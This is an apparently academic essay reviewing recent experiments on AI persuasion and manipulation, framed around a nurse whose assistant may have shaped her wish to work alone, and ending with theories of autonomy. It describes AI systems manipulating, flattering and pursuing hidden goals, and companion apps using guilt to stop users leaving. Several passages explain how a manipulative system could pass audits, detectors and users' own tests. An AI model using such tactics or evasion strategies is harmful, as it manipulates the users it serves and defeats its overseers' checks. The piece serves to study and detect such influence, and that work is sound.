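A half-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled human could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

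The human persuaders had strong encouragement to do well. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points) | Lead of the unrestricted AI (points) |
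|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

The unrestricted AI shifted attitudes by 13 or 14 points, depending on the experiment. Of people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of humans. No individual human's estimated effect reliably exceeded the AI's.

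The last row of the table suggests why. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

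The researchers told the AI to provide information because earlier work had found that this was the most persuasive strategy. On Klenk's account, that choice is a reason to call the AI's influence manipulative, because the purpose of giving the information was not to reveal reasons. On most of the other definitions, someone who changes her mind about a tax after learning a dozen true and relevant facts about it has not been manipulated, and a large shift in her attitude isn't evidence that she has.

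The accuracy of the claims complicates this defence. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. Participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of false claims (0.05). The researchers didn't randomly vary accuracy, so these are only associations, but they suggest that many participants who changed their minds for good reasons would also have changed them for bad ones.

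The experiments provide little evidence about the third outcome, awareness. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, or ask them which they thought it was. They didn't ask because most people took part several times and the question might have affected their later conversations.

### Money and signatures

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action, donating to charity. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either a canvasser or Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed the model to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

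The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21 pence. The AI both persuaded more people to give and drew larger gifts. The money was real, though a pound that someone has just received from a researcher is easier to give away than her own savings. As with the policy arguments, facts about what a donation does can be a good reason to make one.

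Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, came closer to testing manipulation itself. These Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between two fictitious funds, one safe and one risky, or chose between two fictitious food supplements.

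A third of the participants read slanted information cards. The rest talked with a model that had a hidden goal of persuading them towards one option. For half of those who talked with the model, it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, it was given the goal without any mention of such tactics and instructed not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

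Everyone then had a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also give up or risk some of their bonus based on their decision. The table shows how the two versions of the model compared with the cards.

| Subject | Beliefs | Signing or seeking advice | Committing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs | Both versions led more people to sign | No clear difference |
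| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs | No clear difference | Both versions led more people to invest |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The health results were mixed. The model with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the other version was less successful than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on medical topics may have made the model duller to talk to. The health cards also looked like reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually persuasive.

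Because the cards were slanted too, the comparison measures what conversation adds to one-sided information, and the total effect of either version could have been larger. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones, so an effect found in Britain may not generalize to India.

In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two versions were equally effective on most measures. Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in the direction the model argued for, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more. The model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, so we can't infer from these associations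 which tactics work.

An AI system's success in changing someone's mind is weak evidence that it manipulated them. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have changed her mind in response to a sound argument, a manipulative one or both. Even in the version with manipulative instructions, more than two-thirds of the replies about policy contained none of the eight tactics the researchers looked for.

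### Moral choices

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues tested 165 people in Russia on 18 moral dilemmas in which one person must die to save several. A control group answered alone. Some of the others joined a video call with six supposed fellow participants and answered after four of them had given the same reply. The rest answered after hearing from an "AI" that gave only its decision, or from an "AI" that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the supposed participants or the "AI" gave an answer that went against what people in the control group usually said.

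The AI was really a set of robotic voice recordings that a researcher played at the right moments. On the study's index, where lower scores are meant to indicate more conformity, scores were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that gave none. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons can influence moral choices about as much as a unanimous human group.

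This conclusion needs caution because the paper's description of its index is unclear. It describes the index as the distance from reference answers derived from the control group, but the AI and the human group argued against the control group's usual answers. Taken literally, a low score would then mean resistance to influence. The researchers presumably intended the reverse.

If their reading is right, the difference between the two AI conditions is the most interesting result. A person can weigh an appeal to reducing harm, or to the distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it. The group that heard the AI's reasons may therefore have conformed more because some members found them convincing.

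Participants also answered aloud immediately after the AI did, so they may have gone along with it without changing their view. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports an experiment that addressed this problem with a much simpler task. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answers in 33% of the trials where it disagreed with them, and hardly ever when it agreed. The researchers also compared people's own judgements before and after they worked with the algorithm, and found that these had become more biased. To run a similar test with moral dilemmas, researchers would have to ask people for their views again after the AI had gone.

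### What people notice

The participants who used biased autocomplete were mostly unaware of its influence. Other studies from 2026 suggest that this is not always so.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to rate four products, including a camera and some bin bags, as possible purchases for a friend. Participants rated each product after seeing its description, again after reading either an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers had rewritten the summaries, which came from Amazon, into matching positive and negative versions. A summary shifted ratings by about 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale, up if it was positive and down if it was negative. The effect was much larger when people read the summary before the reviews than when they read it after them.

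Participants also ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. In about two-thirds of cases, they ranked the summary and the reviews in the order of their actual influence. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved them more, and in only about 5% did they make the opposite mistake. Wang and colleagues infer that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries.

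The inference is reasonable but uncertain. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they asked about helpfulness rather than influence. A shopper might know that a negative summary had put her off a camera and still consider it unhelpful. Even on this measure, participants had some idea of what had influenced them, since the sources they ranked higher tended to have affected them more.

The clearest evidence of awareness comes from an experiment on personalisation. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The stocks were similar enough that any order was defensible, and the AI argued for an order the researchers had chosen in advance. For one group, it matched its manner of speaking to each participant's personality. For a second, it framed its arguments around each participant's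 circumstances and values. A third group got both kinds of personalisation and a fourth got neither. All four groups got the same evidence and recommendation.

When the AI used people's circumstances and values, the share who changed their ranking rose from 35% to 59%, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's choice roughly doubled. Matching their personality had no reliable effect on their rankings. Participants noticed the personalisation and reported feeling more influenced, but they didn't think the AI was any more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. People who began further from its recommendation moved further towards it, though they thought its advice was less correct.

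So people can notice an influence and still be affected by it. They might also welcome it, since someone who hears how an investment suits her retirement plans may be glad of the help. Rahman and colleagues can't tell whether their participants approved of being influenced or merely noticed it, and the difference matters for autonomy.

Their participants also had an advantage over Lena, because they had written down their own rankings shortly before the conversation and could see if they had changed them.

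### Warnings and labels

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether warning people about a writing assistant's bias would reduce its influence on their attitudes. They warned participants either before or after they used the assistant, and neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on a sycophantic assistant, meaning one that flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. They recruited people who had been in a dispute in their own lives, such as one over excluding somebody, and analysed data from 2,610 of them. Everyone discussed the dispute with a model whose instructions were to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. They saw one of four screens:

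- no label
- a banner saying that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a banner adding that it might validate them even when they were wrong
- the same warning, with a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger warnings made people trust the assistant slightly less and see it as slightly less objective (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). Neither warning made people feel less understood or cared for by the assistant. Neither significantly reduced their belief that they had been in the right or increased their willingness to apologise or make amends.

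Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the assistant without protecting them from its influence. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than their title suggests. The strongest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size.

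The researchers had also decided beforehand to treat a label as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were right, the results for both strong warnings were compatible with improvements of up to about 0.2. For their willingness to repair the relationship, the data ruled out an improvement of that size from the strongest warning. The safest conclusion is that such labels help a little at best.

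One possible explanation is that people accept that a bias affects others but not themselves. The influence could also work through the feeling of being understood, which the labels left intact. Or people may not know how much to correct for a bias, even when they know about it. If Lena learned that her assistant tended to praise solitude, she still wouldn't know whether to discount her wish to leave by a tenth or altogether.

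Every participant in this experiment talked with the sycophantic model, so the experiment could not measure the model's own effect. Ibrahim and colleagues rely for that on earlier work, in which sycophantic conversations made people less willing to repair conflicts and less satisfied with their real social interactions. The drop in satisfaction is particularly relevant to Lena, because someone who finds company less satisfying may come to want less of it.

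### Months later

Nearly all these experiments measured people's answers or actions in the same session as the influence. Hackenburg and colleagues are an important exception. In September 2026, they contacted all the participants in their four experiments.

Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the three policy experiments rated the same positions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, and its lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points.

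About four and a half months after their conversations, participants in the charity experiment received another £1 and could again decide how much to give. The researchers could not detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations. Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing for a lasting motive. If the AI had made people care more about Save the Children, some of them should still have been giving more. The researchers could have missed a small effect, but the original gifts seem to have come mostly from a passing impulse or from reasons that people later forgot.

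That is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so for Lena, who has talked with her assistant every day for six months. Daily conversations might renew an effect before it fades, turning a preference into a habit and then a plan, or they might stop influencing people after the first few weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues say future studies should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

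In their experiments, the researchers also used the AI to try to move every participant towards a stated position on one issue, so they knew which question to ask afterwards. An assistant tuned for conversation time might change different users in different ways, and a survey on any one subject could then find no average change.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

Usage records let researchers study conversations they did not arrange. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones, and no researcher read users' messages without permission.

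They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which is the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example of the second kind is a person who cares about a forest but whom an assistant unconsciously pressures into thinking that economic needs should come first. This kind is close to upstream influence, though it assumes that she has authentic values to compare the new judgement with.

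A person's authentic values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for distortion. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for instance, the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

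Milder cases were much more common on personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, the assistant called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were dating and seemed to send the answers word for word.

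The researchers also found evidence that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about one in 2,100) and had acted against their values in 0.018% (about one in 5,600). Some users sent messages that the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These figures depend heavily on Claude Opus 4.5, which did the main classification, so one of the company's models was assessing conversations with the company's own assistant. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly easy standard to meet on a four-level scale. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how often the same users would have reached the same beliefs or sent the same messages after talking to a friend.

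In a separate set of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise over about a year to the end of 2025. The cause is uncertain, since different people may have started giving feedback. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings alone could reward some of the behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues, much as the simulated users did in the experiments on thumbs-up feedback.

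Sharma and colleagues found no cases in which an assistant had actually distorted someone's value judgements, but they warn that this doesn't mean there were none. They relied on signs within a single conversation, such as a user saying that she regretted following the assistant or wished she had listened to her gut. Someone whose values had changed without her noticing would have no reason to write that. Lena thinks she should have admitted her wish years ago, so if she mentioned the assistant at all, she would probably thank it.

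## How the shaping of a motive could be detected

To find out whether the assistant caused Lena's wish, someone would have to compare what she wants now with what she would have wanted if she had never used it. Nobody can observe that baseline, because she did use it. A colleague who never had the assistant is a poor substitute, since the colleague differs from Lena in many other ways.

Kanwal and Tran give a formula that makes the difficulty plain. They measure a system's influence on a person's preferences at time $t$ as

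$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for her preferences, $\pi$ for the system's behaviour, $\pi_0$ for a baseline behaviour, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the ways things could go, and $d$ for some measure of distance. For anyone who has already used the system, the baseline half of the formula describes events that never happened. Researchers also have to infer preferences from behaviour, and somebody has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. The choice alone could settle Lena's case, because the assistant may have changed her a great deal compared with six months of quiet evenings but very little compared with six months of talking to a sympathetic friend about night shifts.

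### One person and many

For groups, randomisation solves the problem. If researchers give the assistant to half of a large group of nurses, chosen by lot, the other half shows what the first half would have been like on average without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

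people. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations therefore takes about 390 nurses in each half, which a company with a million users could easily find.

The same shift would be very hard to notice in one nurse, because it would move her from the 50th to the 58th percentile in how much she wants to work alone. If we picked one nurse at random from each half, the one with the assistant would have the stronger wish to work alone 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

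People vary widely in how much their beliefs shift, even when the average effect is large. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), participants sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. Among the 250 who had no protection, agreement with the belief the agent was promoting rose by an average of 15 points out of 100. The standard deviation was 25 points, so for many of them agreement must have stayed the same or fallen.

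Group results can still help Lena estimate whether the assistant changed her decision. Suppose that without the assistant, 5% of nurses would want solitude strongly enough to resign. If the wish follows a bell curve and the assistant strengthens everyone's by 0.2 standard deviations, that share rises to about 7.4%. About a third of the users who resign would have stayed without the assistant. If the assistant also persuades some nurses to stay, the same overall rise means that it caused more than a third of the resignations. Lena can't learn from these figures whether she belongs to that third, but they would give her a better starting estimate than she could get by searching her feelings.

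### Tests a person can use

Without such a study, Lena could begin by asking who gains from her wish. A nurse who works alone at home has more time to talk to an assistant and fewer colleagues to talk to, which benefits a company that tunes its assistant for longer conversations. Asking this can help Lena detect influence that serves a goal she can identify. But she would get false alarms wherever interests coincide, as when a gym profits from a member who came to love exercise without its influence. She could also miss influence whose beneficiary is hidden. If a recruiter for telephone advice lines secretly paid the assistant's makers, Lena wouldn't know to count the recruiter among those who benefit.

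People seldom question an agent's motives during a conversation. In a study by Smith and colleagues, some participants used an interface that displayed a warning, after the agent's third reply, that the agent could be manipulative. Even in that group, fewer than 5% of messages challenged the agent's motives, and participants disputed its claims about six times as often. Participants without the interface rated the agent's intentions 5 out of 7 on average.

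Another test is to stop using the assistant for two weeks and see whether the wish fades. This detects wishes that need constant renewal. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study before the 2018 American election in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But that study had a comparison group who kept using Facebook, and Lena has none. If she takes her two weeks during a holiday, the wish may fade because she is sleeping better. Wishes that nobody shaped also fade, as do the effects of good arguments once people forget them.

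An influencer that expects the test can try to create wishes that outlast a break. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, so lasting effects are possible for at least some beliefs. The influencer can also make the break harder to take. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the apps used tactics such as guilt or a hint at something the user would miss. In controlled chats with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase.

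Lena could also find out how her wish arose and see whether she still has it. If the wish disappears when she reads the company's tuning targets, it probably depended on her not knowing them. Smith and colleagues did something similar at the end of their experiment. They told everyone about the agent's hidden incentive and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, but people who learned of the manipulation only then still rated the advice more favourably, on all five questions, than people who had seen warnings during the conversation. Learning of the manipulation late seems to leave part of its influence in place. The researchers didn't ask again about the belief itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the belief remained.

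This test can also make people give up wishes that were their own. After the revelation, Smith and colleagues' participants trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start, and Lena might likewise abandon a sensible plan out of disgust with the company. An influencer can pass the test by using only facts and arguments that Lena will still accept when she knows why it chose them. The test does not settle whether such an influence would be acceptable.

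Finally, Lena could ask people who knew her before she started talking to the assistant whether the wish surprises them. Her sister remembers years of Lena's choices, and six months of conversation with the assistant haven't influenced those memories. If Lena always volunteered for the Christmas shift because she loved the company, her sister may notice a change that Lena has explained away. But people hide wishes from their families, and some authentic decisions, such as leaving a religion, surprise everyone.

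An influencer can pass this test by moving slowly or by attaching the new wish to an old trait. Shen and colleagues imagine a lonely user whose chatbot has a hidden incentive to make her dependent. Because it knows she is introverted, it offers to be the one place she comes to. Lena's sister might well agree that Lena was always the quiet one. The more Lena acts on a wish for solitude, the less her sister sees of her, and the less chance her sister has to notice a change.

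### Combining the signs

No single test is conclusive, but Lena can combine the results of several using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when there is new evidence. Her wish was "shaped" if she would not have it without the assistant's influence. She starts with a 10% probability that it was shaped, or odds of 1 to 9. For each result, she estimates how likely it would be if the wish were shaped and how likely if it were not, then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the first to the second. The numbers here are invented.

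| Sign | Chance if shaped | Chance if not shaped | Ratio | Probability that the wish was shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 10% |
| It feels like mine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| It serves the assistant's goal | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |
| It fades after two weeks away | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 40% |

Lena probably trusts her feeling that the motive is her own more than any other sign, but it is not evidence of whether the motive was shaped, because she would expect to have that feeling either way. Growing certainty may be no better as evidence. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their own answers rose by about 11 points both in the group that the agent had influenced a lot and in the group that it had barely influenced.

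The 40% depends heavily on the starting estimate. After seeing the same signs, someone who started at 1% would end at about 6%, and someone who started at 50% would end at about 86%. Two reasonable friends could therefore see the same evidence about Lena and still disagree sharply.

The calculation also assumes that the last two signs are independent given each hypothesis, so if Lena knew whether the wish was shaped, observing one sign would not change the probability of the other. This could easily be false, because a passing low mood might make her both want solitude and talk to the assistant more, without the assistant causing either. Unshaped wishes that happen to serve the assistant's goal would then fade more often than other unshaped wishes. If the chance of fading for such wishes were 0.35 instead of 0.25, the final figure would be about 32%.

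An influencer that aims for lasting wishes is a bigger problem for the calculation. If shaped wishes fade only as often as others, Lena learns nothing from two weeks away, and the probability that her wish was shaped stays at 25%. If only one shaped wish in ten fades, a wish that fades lowers that probability to about 12%, while one that persists raises it to about 29%. So Lena can't interpret her two weeks without some idea of what the influencer was trying to achieve.

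### Tests for outsiders

Companies and independent auditors can make comparisons that users can't. The most informative is a randomised holdout, in which a random group of users doesn't get a feature that everyone else gets. The makers of Lena's assistant could give a random tenth of their users a version without the tuning for conversation time, then ask all users every few months what they want from their work. Any systematic difference between the two groups' answers would show the effect of the tuning, even if no user had noticed it and no researcher could explain it.

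Comparisons with a holdout group can give false alarms when researchers test too many questions. With 20 independent questions, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one apparent effect when none exists. Departures can also be mistaken for changes in people. If a news site drives its moderate readers away, the remaining readers will be more extreme on average even if nobody's views have changed. Researchers therefore have to follow everyone they assigned, including those who left.

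A holdout can also miss real effects, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. It can miss an effect on a vulnerable minority too. If the tuning shifts 2% of users by one standard deviation and leaves the rest alone, the average shift is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it would require about 39,000 people in each group. A company that runs its own holdout can also choose questions unlikely to reveal an effect.

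Auditors could instead compare what a system wrote to different users. Lena has seen only her own conversations, but someone with logs from 10,000 users might find that the assistant praised solitude to nurses, students and widowers. Repetition alone would not show manipulation, since the same good advice can apply to many people. Anyone who sleeps four hours a night, for example, should probably sleep more. A better check is whether the advice varies with facts that ought to affect it. If the assistant praised solitude just as warmly to people who had complained of loneliness, it was not responding to their reasons. A manipulative system could still pass these checks by varying its wording, relying on tone, or choosing which true things to leave out.

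No person can read that many logs, and automated methods have so far done badly at finding the conversations that changed people's beliefs. Shen and colleagues collected conversations between 1,035 people and an AI system that, in most conditions, was trying to steer them towards a hidden goal. They applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion and compared the scores with how much each person's belief had changed. Nearly all the correlations were close to zero, and the highest, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was 0.14. The methods may still have recognised manipulative language correctly, because people can read a lot of it without changing their beliefs.

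Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better. Their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real changes, but typically missed by 20 to 22 points on the 100-point scale. Since the standard deviation of the changes was about 22 points, predicting the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. Adding information about participants' personalities and backgrounds did not consistently improve the predictions.

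Auditors can also check whether a system changes tactics when a user resists, since trying different ways to reach the same result distinguishes an optimiser from other outside causes. De Freitas and colleagues' study of goodbyes was a simple check of this kind. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with an app, then said it was leaving. More elaborate checks could have the simulated user reject an argument, change the subject or claim to be happy already.

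This check would wrongly flag a good maths tutor, who also tries another explanation when the first one fails. Auditors can reduce the problem by changing what the simulated user wants. A tutor will switch from algebra to geometry if the pupil asks, but Lena's cousin Marek will steer any conversation back to his business.

A patient influencer could pass a check for stubbornness by giving way. Smith and colleagues told their agent to back off whenever a participant resisted, never to pursue the same incentive twice in a row, and to drop any tactic after three uses. The agent might have passed such a check, yet it moved unprotected participants by 15 points.

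### Alerts during the conversation

Tools that warn people during a chat can look for suspicious replies without establishing a baseline, and they leave the user to decide what to do. For *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built an animated dog that sits beside a chat window. A separate language model checks each reply for five "dark patterns", or manipulative design features: flattery, favouritism towards a brand, claims to have human feelings or memories, topics the user never raised, and harmful suggestions.

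The researchers tested the dog with 150 Americans, who planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot's script called for dark patterns in 10 of its 28 replies. When the detector found one, the dog barked and displayed a question about the exchange. One group could dismiss the question, and another had to answer it in writing before continuing. Two other groups got only a briefing about dark patterns beforehand, and a control group got no help.

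The control group followed 71.7% of the chatbot's steered recommendations, while the group that could dismiss the alerts followed 53.7%. The other three groups followed around 60%, which was not significantly different from the control group. When the chatbot praised the more expensive and worse-rated of two hotels, half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts. With 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish that dismissible alerts work better than the alternatives.

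The alerts changed choices without making people report more awareness. Participants could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. When asked afterwards how present dark patterns had been, the group with dismissible alerts gave an average rating of 3.1 out of 7 and the control group 3.5, a difference that was not significant. Some people may have seen no point in flagging a message that an alert had just marked. Others may have become wary of whatever the chatbot suggested. The measure of compliance covered only steered choices, so it can't distinguish resistance to manipulation from a general reluctance to take advice.

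The detector's errors make general wariness more plausible. In the trials that Poonsiriwong and colleagues used to select the detector, 85% of its alarms were correct and it caught 93% of the scripted patterns. In the group with dismissible alerts, it missed, per person, just over one of the ten patterns and raised about four alarms on replies with no scripted pattern. Most of these extra alarms were probably false, because human coders found dark patterns in 2% of the unscripted replies they checked. About two in three of the detector's alarms in this group were therefore correct.

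The detector's alarms would be less reliable in ordinary use, where manipulative replies are presumably much rarer than one in three. If one reply in a hundred contained a dark pattern and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, and people would soon learn to ignore them.

A detector can also correct replies before anyone sees them. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports on SHIELD, a language model instructed to supervise companion chatbots. Across five chatbots, it reduced the rate of emotionally inappropriate replies from 10–16% to 3–8% and preserved 95% of appropriate interactions. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out, that evaluation used synthetic, single-turn conversations, so it did not test influence that builds up over months.

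Detectors seem to work best on questions with checkable answers. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a program that sorted a model's sales replies into accurate, misleading and false matched human labels in all 30 test cases, although a test that small can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. A second program, which judged the slant of a committee discussion, matched human labels in only 76.9% of cases, and the researchers dropped it.

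The largest reported benefit comes from DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues gave to 238 of their participants. After the agent's third reply, the interface displayed a warning that the agent could be manipulative. It then labelled each reply that used a manipulative tactic and let people see the phrase, the tactic's name and the hidden incentive behind it. Beliefs shifted 3.3 points towards the agent's objective with the interface and 15.3 points without it, a reduction of 78%. General warnings about AI systems have mostly failed, so the specific detail may have helped. Participants discussed beliefs they had initially rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, so the agent may not have caused the whole shift in either group.

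DISARM achieved this by taking its labels from the agent's own plan, which no ordinary user can see. The researchers had made the agent choose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply. When two of them labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. Lena's assistant may be harder still to check, because its makers tuned it for conversation time and it may never have had a plan about solitude for anyone to read.

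## Whether an implanted motive can be one's own

Suppose we knew for certain that Lena would never have wanted to work alone if she hadn't used the assistant. Lena might not mind. She has thought the wish over, likes having it, and points out that everybody gets their wishes from somewhere. Her sister might reply that this one belongs to the company. They agree about everything that happened, so they must disagree about what makes a motive a person's own.

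On structural accounts of autonomy, whether a motive is a person's own depends on how it fits with the rest of her mind now. Historical accounts add a condition about how she came to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares the properties that matter on structural accounts to weight and shape, which an object has regardless of its past. Historical properties are more like being a genuine dollar bill, since even a perfect copy is counterfeit if the wrong people printed it.

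### Endorsement and its regress

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. In the 1970s, Gerald Dworkin similarly treated a motive as authentic if the person identifies with it. On both views, Lena's wish is her own because she endorses it.

But the endorsing desire is only another desire. Lena may want to be moved by her wish for solitude and also wish she didn't want to be moved by it. If a desire becomes hers only when a higher-order desire endorses it, the higher-order desire needs endorsement too, and so on without end. If the series stops, the account has to explain why the last desire is hers when no further desire endorses it.

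Frankfurt tried several ways to stop the regress. In 1987 he suggested that a person identifies with a desire when she has an unopposed higher-order desire in its favour and judges that thinking longer wouldn't change her mind. An addict who has drearily stopped resisting could pass that test without identifying with his addiction, so Frankfurt later required active, wholehearted commitment.

Gary Watson appealed instead to a person's judgements about what is valuable, but David Velleman asked why those judgements should represent where she stands any more than her desires do. Michael Bratman answers by appealing to policies that govern a person's other plans, such as a commitment to work after dinner. He thinks these policies better represent where she stands because they connect the parts of her life over time.

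Each proposal says that some part of a person's mind makes her motives her own, but a manipulator could implant that part too. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, quotes Robert Kane's example of Walden Two, the fictional community in a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Its members can do whatever they want, because the community has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. They are wholehearted and thoroughly satisfied with themselves, but Kane thinks their wills are not their own, since other people created their purposes.

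Frankfurt disagrees. He holds that a manipulator could give someone an entirely new character, and that she would then be responsible for what she did with it. He argues that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or another person's design. In a passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, he says the same about autonomy. His view implies that Lena is right, not her sister.

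Bratman can object to some manipulation, because implanting new values may cut a person off from her earlier plans. That happened to Sally, the kind woman who woke up with a killer's values. This is harder to say of Lena, whose plans each week grew out of the previous week's.

### How the motive arose

Alfred Mele pairs the story of Sally with that of Chuck, the killer whose values the psychologists copied. When Chuck was young, he enjoyed torturing animals but had some misgivings, and he freely set out to get rid of those misgivings and succeeded. Chuck and Sally now have similar values and reason in similar ways, so their present states of mind alone can't explain why many people blame only Chuck. The pair is therefore an argument for also considering how people came to have their values.

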